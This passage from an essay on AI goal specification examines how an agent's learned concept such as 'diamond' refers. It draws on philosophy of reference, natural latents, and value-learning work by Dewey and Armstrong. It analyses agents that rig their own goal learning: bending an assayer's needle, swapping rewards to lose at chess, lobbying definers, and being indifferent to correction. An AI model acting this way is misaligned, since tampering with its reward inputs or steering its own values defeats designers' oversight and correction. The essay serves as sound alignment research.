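Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is the best-known argument that a test can't settle what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In the sixteenth century nobody could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both planets would have described what they called "water" in the same way. Yet many philosophers judge that the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that is what was in each planet's rivers.

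We can run the same experiment on the diamond agent. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one learned its concept from diamonds and the other learned on a planet where jewellers have always sold a different mineral that looks the same and scratches glass just as well. The two agents have the same present test. If Putnam is right, their present kinds differ, so an agent that visited the other's planet should leave the local stones alone.

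Saul Kripke described how a word could keep its reference as it passes from person to person. Someone fixes the reference at a "baptism", for example by pointing at a sample, and other people pick up the word, intending to use it for the same thing. Someone who learns the name "Richard Feynman" through a long chain of speakers can refer to him while knowing only that he was a famous physicist.

Nothing in an agent's training looks much like a baptism. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that theories like Kripke's are too closely tied to human habits, and they look for a more abstract version. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that rates loan applicants. They propose that its output is about being high risk because, in training, it scored well when it matched cases that people had labelled "high risk" and badly when it didn't. By the same reasoning,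 an agent's concept is about diamonds if its training rewarded it for picking out stones that people had labelled as diamonds. (A concept that a model learned by predicting unlabelled video would need some other anchor.)

However, the stones in the training set were diamonds, lumps of carbon, crystals and gemstones all at once. An agent that had contact with one of these had contact with all of them, and each would give it something different to do:

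| What the concept refers to | A cheap way to get more of it |
|---|---|
| Carbon | Burn wood to charcoal |
| Crystals | Let salt water evaporate |
| Gemstones | Polish amethysts |
| Diamond | Run the presses |

Philosophers call this the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as", because the theory has to explain how someone names a sample as gold and not as a shiny metal. One reply that Iikawa and Sasaki consider in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* is that each thing has an essence at each level of a single hierarchy, so that a tiger is also a mammal and an animal, and the person naming it has one level in mind. They object that scientific kinds don't form a single hierarchy. Newtonian fluids, for instance, belong to both physics and chemistry.

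The other reply is that the word refers partially to every candidate, as Field said of Newton's "mass". On this view, "water" in the sixteenth century referred partially to both H2O and XYZ, so someone who called XYZ "water" made no mistake. Nor would an agent that collected stones from the wrong planet have done anything wrong. The reply therefore gives up the judgement that made Twin Earth persuasive.

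Designers could narrow the candidates by also showing the agent charcoal, salt and amethyst, labelled "not diamond". That would exclude the first three rows of the table. It would leave open whether laboratory-grown stones or lonsdaleite count. Lonsdaleite is a rare mineral found in meteorites. Each of its carbon atoms has four neighbours, as in diamond, but in a different arrangement.

There are further candidates for what a neural network's concept refers to. Cappelen and Dever point out that a detector trained on photographs of stop signs must be responding to some complicated property of the pixels. Small changes to a picture, such as a few bits of coloured tape on the sign, can make such systems fail completely, which suggests that a picture can show a stop sign without having that property. The training photographs of diamonds also had pixel patterns in common, and contact with samples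 doesn't rule out those patterns as what the concept refers to.

It is also unclear when contact with new things stops affecting what a concept refers to. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a boy nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers take him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the boy, but as the villagers learn more about the stranger, it comes to refer to the stranger instead. Evans held that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. If concepts work like this, an agent that learned a concept from diamonds and then handled zirconia for ten years might end up with a concept that refers to zirconia, even if nobody deliberately retrained it.

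### Relying on other speakers

People also refer to things by relying on those who know more. In an example from Tyler Burge, a man with arthritis comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because doctors use "arthritis" only for ailments of the joints, and he means the same thing by the word as they do. An agent's concept could likewise refer to whatever gemmologists mean by "diamond". Their usage, rather than the samples, would then determine whether the concept is about carbon, crystals or gemstones.

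The agent would still need to know which people to rely on. Until 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission's guidance for jewellers defined a diamond as a natural mineral, while a physicist would have counted a laboratory-grown stone as a diamond too.

This kind of reliance normally goes through a shared word. An agent that learned its concept from silent video has no word for diamonds, so it isn't clear how it could rely on gemmologists. A language model has the word, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that it may be, because the text a model learns from has a history that connects it to the world.

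*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) discusses the example of Lucy, who picked up the name "Peano" from other speakers. Her only belief about Peano is false, but she still refers to him. The paper accepts that she does, but doubts that her intentions play no part. Kripke also thought that intentions matter. If I hear of Napoleon and give the name to my pet aardvark, my use of it has a causal connection to the emperor, but I am talking about the aardvark. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) observes that Kripke needs an intention to separate the chain that leads to the aardvark from the one that leads to the emperor, and that it is not obvious that a language model has such an intention. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that a model's words inherit a connection to earlier human uses, but denies that this fully explains what reference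 is.

More importantly for a goal pointer, all this is about words. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) assumes that written words can refer without assuming that language models themselves can. Similarly, a model's word "diamond" might refer to diamonds because ours does, while the internal element that the designers found and attached the goal to responds to glitter. How gemmologists use the word doesn't determine what that element refers to unless something in the agent ties the element to their use.

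Even if something settles which kind the concept refers to, the agent must rely on what gemmologists mean at some particular time. If its concept refers to what they mean today, the goal is de re. If it refers to whatever they will mean at the end of the year, the agent has a reason to lobby them to change what they mean, just as the de dicto miner preferred the assayer who certified every stone as diamond.

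### The most natural kind that fits

David Lewis proposed that a word refers to the property that best combines fit with how people use the word and naturalness. In his sense, a property is natural if the things that have it are really similar, rather than just grouped together in an arbitrary list.

Suppose that a thousand stones are labelled "diamond", but three of them are mislabelled zirconias. The property of being a diamond fits 997 of the labels. The property of being a diamond or one of those three stones fits all thousand, but it is very unnatural, so Lewis's proposal favours diamond. Cappelen and Dever raise the same difficulty about mislabelled loan applicants. SmartCredit's concept refers to a gerrymandered property that covers the mislabelled applicants if it refers to whatever the cases with one label actually share, but not if it refers to what the person labelling the cases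 intended.

They also consider a rule close to Lewis's, on which the concept refers to the simplest property that reliably scores well against the labels. Which property that is can depend on how training measures error. The Brier score squares the gap between the probability the system gave and the truth, while log loss uses the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If a system lowers the probability it gives to a real diamond being a diamond from 1% to 0.1%, its Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, but its log loss rises by half. So if an agent is confidently wrong about black diamonds, "diamond" may still fit well enough by the Brier score, while log loss favours a clumsier property that excludes the black ones.

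Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing between such rules by asking which would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. The answer depends on how common black diamonds are in the system's surroundings and on what people plan to do with its output. This test is sensible for a system that produces reports for people, but odder for an agent's goal, because what the agent has been pursuing would depend partly on what other people wanted to find out.

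Lewis's proposal also needs a rule for weighing fit against naturalness. Carbon is an element, so it is presumably at least as natural a kind as diamond, and every real diamond in the training set is carbon. If the agent never saw charcoal or graphite in training, carbon fits its samples as well as diamond does. Its concept might then refer to carbon on grounds of naturalness, in which case the agent could satisfy its goal by making charcoal.

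### Letting later usage decide

According to all of these theories, which kind a concept refers to depends on facts that are already in place when the agent consults its goal. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, argues for temporal externalism, the view that what we mean now can also depend on how people later use our words.

Jackman's main example is Edwin, who lives on an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly. He calls them "aves". If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the sky, he will call it an ave, and when it lands he will conclude that not all aves are alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he will say it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he will conclude that other things can fly too. Either way, he will think he is using the word as he always has. Jackman thinks he would be right in both cases, so what Edwin meant by "ave" before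 the aeroplane came depends on whether he later first sees one in the sky or on the ground.

In a real case of this sort, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a zebra from Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking one, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and gradually merge into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have said that Grant's zebra lives across most of East Africa.

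Later usage can't give just any meaning to a word as earlier speakers used it. Jackman calls an outcome "accessible" if it keeps enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and classifications, and if no rival outcome keeps significantly more. People once used "girl" for children of both sexes. Its present meaning wasn't accessible to them, so the word's meaning has changed, and they weren't mistaken when they called a boy a girl.

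If temporal externalism is right, and the kind that the agent's concept will come to refer to is accessible from today's usage, then, in the earlier notation,

$$K(c_0,w_0)=K(c_w,w)$$

A present-kind agent pursues what is on the left side, and a de dicto agent that follows kinds instead of tests pursues what is on the right. So the two readings coincide for every change within the accessible range.

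Gravel is outside that range, because counting it as diamond would mean giving up nearly everything the agent believes about diamonds. Laboratory-grown stones may be inside it for the agent that has seen only mined diamonds, because its concept could refer to either a carbon structure or gems from underground. Suppose this agent can make a thousand stones in its presses or dig ten out of the ground. If it first sees a laboratory-grown stone in a jeweller's tray, it will call the stone a diamond and later be surprised to learn where it came from. It will call the stone an imitation if it first sees it in a press.

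An agent that foresees this and accepts temporal externalism has a reason to visit the jeweller first. Its thousand stones will then have been diamonds all along, and the plan scores 1,000 instead of 10. If the agent held that only past usage settles what the concept refers to, it would have nothing to gain from the visit. It would also be unable to say which plan is better, since pressing scores higher on one interpretation and digging on the other.

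Jackman, in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, allows changes to affect earlier meanings only if their motive is epistemic rather than pragmatic. A trade body that widened its definition of "diamond" to increase sales would therefore not change what earlier speakers meant. The visit to the jeweller is harder to classify, because the agent is honest about each stone it sees but has arranged the order for the sake of its score. The naturalists' case would be similarly hard to classify if a zebra dealer had paid for their trip to the Zambezi.

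Iikawa and Sasaki defend a stricter version, on which a word refers to whatever fits a later theory's central explanation, provided that the theory keeps some of the earlier speakers' descriptions and explains why they hold. Lavoisier wrongly thought that oxygen was the source of all acids, but he still referred to oxygen because modern chemistry accepts and can explain other things he said about it. Later speakers can be wrong about what an earlier speaker referred to, for example if they misjudge which gas an earlier chemist had isolated.

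This gives the diamond agent more guidance than contact alone. The arrangement of the carbon atoms explains why its samples scratched glass. The presence of carbon alone doesn't explain it, since graphite is soft, and neither does the fact that people wear the stones or anything about gravel. But the explanation is the same for mined and laboratory-grown stones, so it doesn't reflect the preference of a person who cares only about mined ones.

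Jackman holds that what someone meant in 1820 can depend on what other naturalists did in 1823, though many people feel that it can't. He replies that this doesn't require later events to cause earlier ones. Later usage is part of the practice to which the earlier remark belonged, so it can affect what the remark meant, much as what happens after a jump can make it a fatal jump. He concedes that if a community splits and the two halves settle on different meanings, the original word had no single meaning.

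That concession matters more for agents than for islanders, because agents are easy to copy. If one copy of the diamond agent came to count laboratory-grown stones as diamonds and another came to exclude them, neither could claim to have discovered what the original wanted. Jackman also admits there may be no conclusive argument for temporal externalism over partial reference. Designers have a practical reason to prefer a theory that uses only facts available today, even if it leaves some cases undecided. Under such a theory, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing how its concept develops.

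### Natural latents

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what in the world corresponds to the variables in a person's head. He points out that an AI that wants to help that person may predict wrongly if it plans with the person's world model, but if it plans with its own, the things the person values may not be defined there at all. A diamond agent that has changed its world model has the same problem with its own earlier goal.

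Wentworth thought some concepts were more fragile than others. The concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and you can learn a good deal about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different world model would have a reason to notice the pattern. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many kinds of mind will converge on the same concepts in this way.

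Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when such a match is certain. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two things an agent can observe, such as two pieces of the same stone. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a "natural latent" over them if it meets two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{mediation:} && P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\\
&\text{redundancy:} && \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\ \text{for some functions } f_1,f_2
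\end{aligned}$$

Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, learning about one piece gives you no further information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either piece alone. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any part of the container, and once you know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one corner give you almost no information about those in another.

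Suppose Alice and Bob have different world models but agree on the probability of every joint outcome of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice can read her latent off either piece, it is something the two pieces have in common. Anything they have in common must pass through Bob's latent, since nothing connects them once we know it, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. For the other direction, Bob is free to use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$, it gives no further information about $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. So Alice can be certain of a translation only if her latent is a function of each piece, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each is a function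 of the other.

Real concepts will satisfy the conditions only roughly, so the theorem has a version with errors. Let $H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)$ be the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when we know Bob's, measured in bits. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) Then

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after we examine only one piece, and $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation.

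Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it a thousand times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another thousand times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Both batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so the bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

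Consider a seam that is either all diamond or all white topaz, with equal chances. Alice's latent is which mineral it is. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are scratch tests at the two ends of the seam, each right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The mineral then mediates exactly, and one test leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it. Suppose Bob's model represents spacings between atoms rather than minerals, but it predicts the tests equally well and fully explains why they tend to agree. By the theorem, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the mineral. For a question with two possible answers, the error rate of the best guess is at most half the uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only Bob's latent could name the mineral correctly at least 92% of the time.

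### When the two readings agree

Alice and Bob can also be one agent before and after it changes its world model. If its diamond concept is a natural latent over the same observations in both models, the old and new versions determine each other, so it matters little whether the agent uses the kind its concept refers to now or the kind it will refer to later. If the new concept in the last example also sorts seams into two groups, the two versions can disagree about at most 8% of them. For seams of 15 stones, the de dicto and present-kind scores therefore differ by at most 1.2 stones on average.

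This is encouraging for cases like the discovery of nuclear physics. The older chemistry and the newer physics make nearly the same predictions about how two halves of a diamond will behave, and both have a variable that explains why the halves are alike.

Naturalness in this sense also helps settle which kind a concept refers to when its samples are carbon, crystals and gemstones at once. Suppose the two halves of a stone have nothing in common except their mineral. We can identify the mineral from either half, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one half from the other, so the mineral is a natural latent. Being carbon isn't one, because if we know only that the stone is carbon, we can still learn from one half whether the other is diamond or graphite. Being a gemstone isn't one either, because we can't tell from a chip whether anybody would wear the stone it came from.

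Jade satisfies redundancy, because we can tell from either half of a pebble whether it is jade. It fails the other condition, because even when we know the pebble is jade, we can still learn from one half whether the other is jadeite or nephrite. Redundancy ensures that any latent that fully explains why the halves match contains enough information to tell whether the pebble is jade. An agent can therefore carry over both the broad concept of jade and the narrower concept of nephrite into its new model, but the theorem doesn't determine which of them the agent wanted.

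For some concepts no natural latent exists. Suppose each pocket of rock holds just two stones, usually of similar size, and the agent's goal is to find "rich" pockets. One stone's weight is only a rough guide to the other's, so we can't infer from a single stone the variable that explains the whole correlation between them. That variable might be how long the pocket took to form in one model and how much carbon was available in another, and the agent may not be able to translate "rich" from one model into the other. Ordinary learning could then make the scores of the de dicto and de re readings diverge widely.

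The diamond concept and the natural variable also diverge when the agent intends them to. If the agent retrains the concept on gravel, it changes what the concept covers, but the natural variable remains in the agent's world model.

### Glitter, grins and chess pieces

The theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. But an agent often changes a concept because its predictions were wrong. If the old model predicted that every clear stone conducts heat well, and the new model corrects this for topaz, then the two models disagree about heat. They may still agree about scratch tests, and the theorem applies to those, but not to the heat observations that prompted the change. The theorem is therefore more useful when an agent redescribes what it already knew than when it discovers a mistake.

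If retraining only swaps the values for diamond and topaz, as in the earlier case of the reward function that kept reading the first number, the old and new latents also determine each other exactly. Someone therefore has to transfer the goal as well as the variable.

The halves of a stone share their mineral, but they also have similar impurities and signs of how the crystal grew, which gemmologists use to tell mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones. A latent that satisfies both conditions has to include all of these features. "Diamond" then names a large group of the latent's values, and whether that group should include laboratory-grown diamonds depends on the goal.

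Human values may fit the conditions much less well than minerals do. Take happiness, with a woman's face and her diary as the two observations. *The Pointers Problem* mentions a smiling face that is really a rictus grin. We can't tell from such a face whether she is happy, so redundancy fails. Mediation also fails if something besides happiness, such as a wish to seem cheerful, affects both her face and her diary. A better pair of observations may exist, but nobody has shown that one does.

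Wentworth and Lorell have evidence that minds converge on many concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had no idea beforehand what sorts of things words refer to. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. However, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that convergence should depend on the type of concept. It predicts that concepts of things we can perceive, such as dogs and trees, will remain fairly stable as AI systems improve, but that theoretical concepts will keep changing, as they have in human physics. A third type exists only because of some purpose. Nobody would think of a pawn without first having a game like chess, so a mind with other purposes might never form the concept. Concepts of many things people value, such as fairness or privacy, seem closer to this third type than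 to the first.

Even if diamond is a natural latent, the designers may have attached the goal to something else. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle shows. Glitter in a photograph of jewellery could meet that condition just as well, and so could the lighting in a particular photographer's studio. An agent might keep a goal that points at one of these intact through every change of world model, and the de dicto and de re readings of that goal would agree, but the goal wouldn't be about diamonds.

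Cappelen and Dever describe a similar problem with a bank's loan system. Its programmers first train it to predict defaults, then costly defaults, and finally train it only on how well the bank is doing. It makes good decisions, but nobody knows which feature of an application it now selects for. It selects for that feature because doing so helps the bank, but this doesn't tell us what the feature is. The diamond agent's designers could likewise know why they rewarded it without knowing which variable its goal became attached to. If the agent kept the labelled stones as well as the pointer, it could at least treat them as evidence about which variable the designers had in mind.

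## Treating the goal as a fixed thing still being learned about

An agent that treats its labelled stones as evidence can have a fixed goal without knowing what the goal is. Its designers had something in mind when they labelled the stones. The agent can't change what that was, so new evidence changes only its opinion about it.

### A mixture of candidate goals

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that works this way. It has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives the probability of each, given everything the agent has done and observed. Write $h$ for a complete history of actions and observations. The score of an action $a$ is then

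$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The agent considers every history that might follow the action and scores it by all the candidates. It weights each candidate by the probability that candidate would have at the end of that history.

Take the jade collector again. It has 12 hours, and it needs two hours to collect each piece of jadeite and one hour for each piece of nephrite. Suppose it is 60% sure that its goal is about jadeite and 40% sure that it is about nephrite. Reading the designers' notes would settle the question, but would take two hours.

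| Plan | Pieces that count if the goal is jadeite | Pieces that count if the goal is nephrite | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect jadeite | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Collect nephrite | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Read the notes, then collect the right one | 5 | 10 | **7** |

The agent reads the notes because it can collect more of the right stone once it knows which stone that is, not because it is curious about its own goal.

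Dewey's agent combines features of both readings. Its goal is de re because it pursues the kind that its concept refers to now, assuming something settles which kind that is. But the agent doesn't know which kind that is, so it has to pursue it under a description, such as "whatever my designers meant by jade". A detective who wants to arrest the murderer, whoever that may be, is in the same position. She may suspect the butler on Monday and the cook on Tuesday, but the murderer is the same person on both days. Tom's wish to marry the prettiest girl in the county is different, because a different girl fits that description once Beth moves in.

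The formula uses the probabilities the agent would have later, and this is essential. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. It can find out, but with a small penalty to its score. If the drone judged every outcome by its present 50-50 mixture, a delivery to either address would count as half a success whatever the drone had learned, so it would never accept the penalty to find out. An agent that scores outcomes this way has the realistic agent's motive to stop learning.

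However, judging outcomes by later opinions looks worryingly like the de dicto rule, which led an agent to retrain itself on gravel. The inner sum in Dewey's formula is a single fixed function of the history, but this doesn't resolve the worry, because we could also restate the de dicto goal as a fixed function. Whether Dewey's formula has the same problem depends on how the agent's actions affect the probabilities $P(U\mid h)$.

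### Cake or death

In his 2015 paper *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong looks for a condition on these probabilities. His main example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It gives each a 50% chance of being right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can also ask which is right.

If the agent has no idea what the answer will be, it asks, because asking is worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$ and not asking is worth $0.5\times3=1.5$. Without asking, it would cause three deaths and give them half weight.

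Now suppose the agent works out in advance that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay at 50-50 until somebody tells it the answer. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people, even though it knows the answer would have been "cake".

An agent that treated the answer as evidence would have changed its mind as soon as it could predict the answer. Armstrong turns this into a requirement he calls "conservation of expected ethics". If $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, then for every action $a$

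$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))$$

Ordinary beliefs work like this. Someone who is 70% sure that a seam is diamond thinks there is a 70% chance that an accurate assay will raise their confidence to 100% and a 30% chance that it will lower it to zero, so the average confidence they expect after the assay is still 70%.

Armstrong found that this requirement isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It expects a score of 1.5, since it will make three of the easy one and count each at half weight. But if a reliable source tells it that the hard one is right, it will make one of those and score 1, so it would rather not hear from this source. Yet the requirement holds, because the agent doesn't know which is the hard one when it hears this, and the probabilities of cake and death each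 stay at 50%.

His stronger version requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as "death is easy". Suppose the agent knows the source would say that the hard option is the right one. Then, given that death is easy, death must already have zero chance of being right, whether or not the agent listens, so the agent gains nothing by refusing to listen.

### Two conditions on learning a goal

Armstrong and colleagues' 2020 paper replaced these requirements with two definitions. Let $\mu$ be an environment, a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. Let $R$ be a reward function the agent might end up with, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy.

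A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if there is some rule $P(R\mid\mu)$, which makes the reward function depend only on the environment, such that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

In other words, the agent learns about its goal only by learning what sort of world it is in.

A learning process is **unriggable** if the average reward function it produces,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

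is the same for every policy. The same must be true from any later point in the history. The agent may change its mind, but it can't push the result in a direction of its choice on average.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If the environment determines the reward function, the average reward function depends only on how likely each environment is, and the agent's policy has no effect on that.

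The converse is false, and the agent that asks a parent whether to be a banker or a doctor is a counterexample. Suppose all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. The agent has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent's career depends on whom it asks, so nothing about the environment determines it in advance.

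In the grid world version, the father is closer, so the agent asks him, follows his advice and expects to score 5.2. The designers treat the mother's answer as correct, and the parents disagree half the time, so the agent averages only 2.45. It would have averaged 5.0 if it had made the longer trip to ask the mother.

In a worse example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Normally the agent gets a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the reward so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger requirement from 2015 would have ruled this out, because the swap changes which result is rewarded for a given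 coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent is rewarded for a white win without the swap, but not with it.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, we can find an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward after every history, if we allow a large enough set of environments. Since an agent's best policy depends only on these averages, the agent will behave the same way under both processes.

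This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the four equally likely combinations, one matching rule assigns the reward functions like this, where $R_B$ is the banker's reward and $R_D$ the doctor's:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| Banker | Doctor | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| Doctor | Banker | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
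| Doctor | Doctor | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely, and their average is exactly $R_B$. So we can describe the agent as learning about a fixed target. But when both parents favour banking, that target penalises success as a doctor, which no parent or designer intended.

The agent that walked to its mother to collect an answer it already knew had a riggable process, as did the one that avoided both parents because it knew they would say "doctor". A riggable process can do more damage than that. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother costs a point by either standard. Before that deduction, the agent would score 10 by the banker's standard and 1 by the doctor's, so it asks the mother and gets $10-1=9$. If it had asked the father, it would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's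 standard and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. It has accepted a loss by every standard it might be learning, just to determine which one it learns. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that any riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

### Tampering with an assay

In the example of the two mines, the agent can dig either 10 stones from mine A that are certain to be diamonds or 15 stones from mine B that have a 70% chance of being diamonds. This time the assay is free, but the agent can bend a needle in the assayer's instrument so that it always reads "diamond".

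| Plan | The result sets the goal | The result is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assay, then dig the better mine | 13.5 | **13.5** |
| Bend the needle, then dig the better mine | **15** | 10.5 |

The process is riggable if the agent's goal becomes whatever is written on the certificate, because the agent can raise the chance that all 15 stones count from 70% to 100% by bending the needle.

If the certificate is only evidence, the agent has to consider how likely this reading would be for diamond and for topaz. A bent needle reads "diamond" for both, so the reading gives no information and the agent is still 70% sure. Digging mine B then scores 10.5. By tampering, the agent has lost information worth three stones. It might still bend the needle to cheat a buyer who trusts the instrument, but it has no reason to do so to settle its own goal.

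Storing the agent's uncertainty as a probability is therefore not enough. The rule for $P(U\mid h)$ must also take account of how a certificate came about. If a designer wrote the rule to treat any certificate as conclusive, an agent following Dewey's formula would bend the needle.

The example also suggests why Armstrong thought his stronger requirement might be too strong. Given that the certificate reads "diamond", the stones are certainly diamonds if the agent left the needle alone, but have only a 70% chance of being diamonds if it bent the needle. The requirement forbids the probability from depending on the action in this way, even though the agent has reasoned perfectly. Armstrong allows that the requirement may need to cover fewer facts, and facts that the agent can bring about itself seem the obvious ones to leave out.

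*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes an agent that rewrites the code of its reward function from one that manipulates the function's inputs. Bending the needle is an example of the second, and it is hard to list in advance every way an agent could manipulate the inputs. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that uses its reward signal as evidence about a utility function. They restrict its actions by a condition on its beliefs, so the designers don't have to specify which actions count as tampering.

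Armstrong and colleagues offer another remedy, which they illustrate with three instructions:

- An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence it.
- If the instruction refers to the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour's time, the agent can write the note itself.
- If it refers to what would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again has no influence. It can still write a note, but the note is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

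The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers could aim the diamond agent at whatever gemmologists would have meant by "diamond" at the end of the year if the agent had never existed. The agent could learn from later discoveries in gemmology but would gain nothing by lobbying gemmologists.

The drawback of this method is that designers must get a great deal right beforehand, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers must also define the terms of the instruction. An agent told to learn by asking a parent needs to know what counts as asking and what counts as a parent, and those may be learned concepts too.

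### Making the agent indifferent instead

Armstrong's 2015 paper contains an alternative that doesn't require a fixed target. The agent has one utility function $u$ now and may receive a signal to change to another, $v$. When it changes, its designers add a constant to the new function to make up for any expected gain or loss:

$$u\;\longrightarrow\;v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid \text{change})+\mathbb{E}(u\mid \text{no change})$$

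Suppose the agent expects 10 diamonds under its old concept and 10 million under a new concept that includes gravel. If its concept changes, its score is the number of things that fit the new concept, minus 10 million, plus 10. It therefore expects a score of 10 either way and has no motive to cause or prevent the change. After the change, it wants gravel as much as any other agent whose concept includes gravel.

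Such an agent lets people correct it but won't help them. It has nothing to gain from a better concept, so it would refuse to pay the assayer even one stone. It also plans as if the change will never happen. If it could collect 10 diamonds today or 12 next week, it would wait for the 12, even if it knew that by next week it would be collecting rubies. Armstrong proves that indifference has this consequence, and adds that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. The agent might also neglect the equipment that delivers its updates, or build other agents without it.

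A learner with a fixed target avoids these oddities because it treats a correction as information about what it wanted all along. Such a learner is hard to build. Dewey's agent has to consider every possible history, and *Value learners & wireheading* argues that simpler versions misbehave. For example, an agent that looks only three years ahead might take out a loan that falls due just after that. A year later, the repayment would be within its three-year horizon and would affect its decisions, so the agent has a reason now to stop its later self from looking that far ahead.

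More recent work has extended parts of this account. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a theorem like Good's for values instead of facts, showing that an agent can expect to gain from pausing to refine its values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that sees what a human does but never the preference behind it. The reward they share in each round depends on the human's preference in that round, which may change between rounds. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn in an "adaptive" setting, which in this literature usually means that later preferences can depend on earlier play.

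If the assistant could influence those preferences, it would be in the position of the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues imagine getting Bob's ratings by asking him in each state of mind, and accept that his answers will contain some error. A value learner could treat all of his answers as evidence about one fixed thing. But then the designers would have to decide how far to trust what he says after his conversion, and they couldn't work that out from the answers alone.

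### Is it a defect to want whatever is right?

Dewey's agent collects nephrite only because nephrite may be what its goal is about, and some philosophers would object to this kind of motive. In 1994 the moral philosopher Michael Smith argued that it is a fault in a person.

Smith starts from the fact that good people's motives reliably follow their moral views. Suppose I intend to vote for one party, and you convince me that it would be right to vote for the other. If I am a good person, I will now want to vote that way. Smith's own explanation is that moral judgements by themselves move anyone who is rational. Another is that good people have a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

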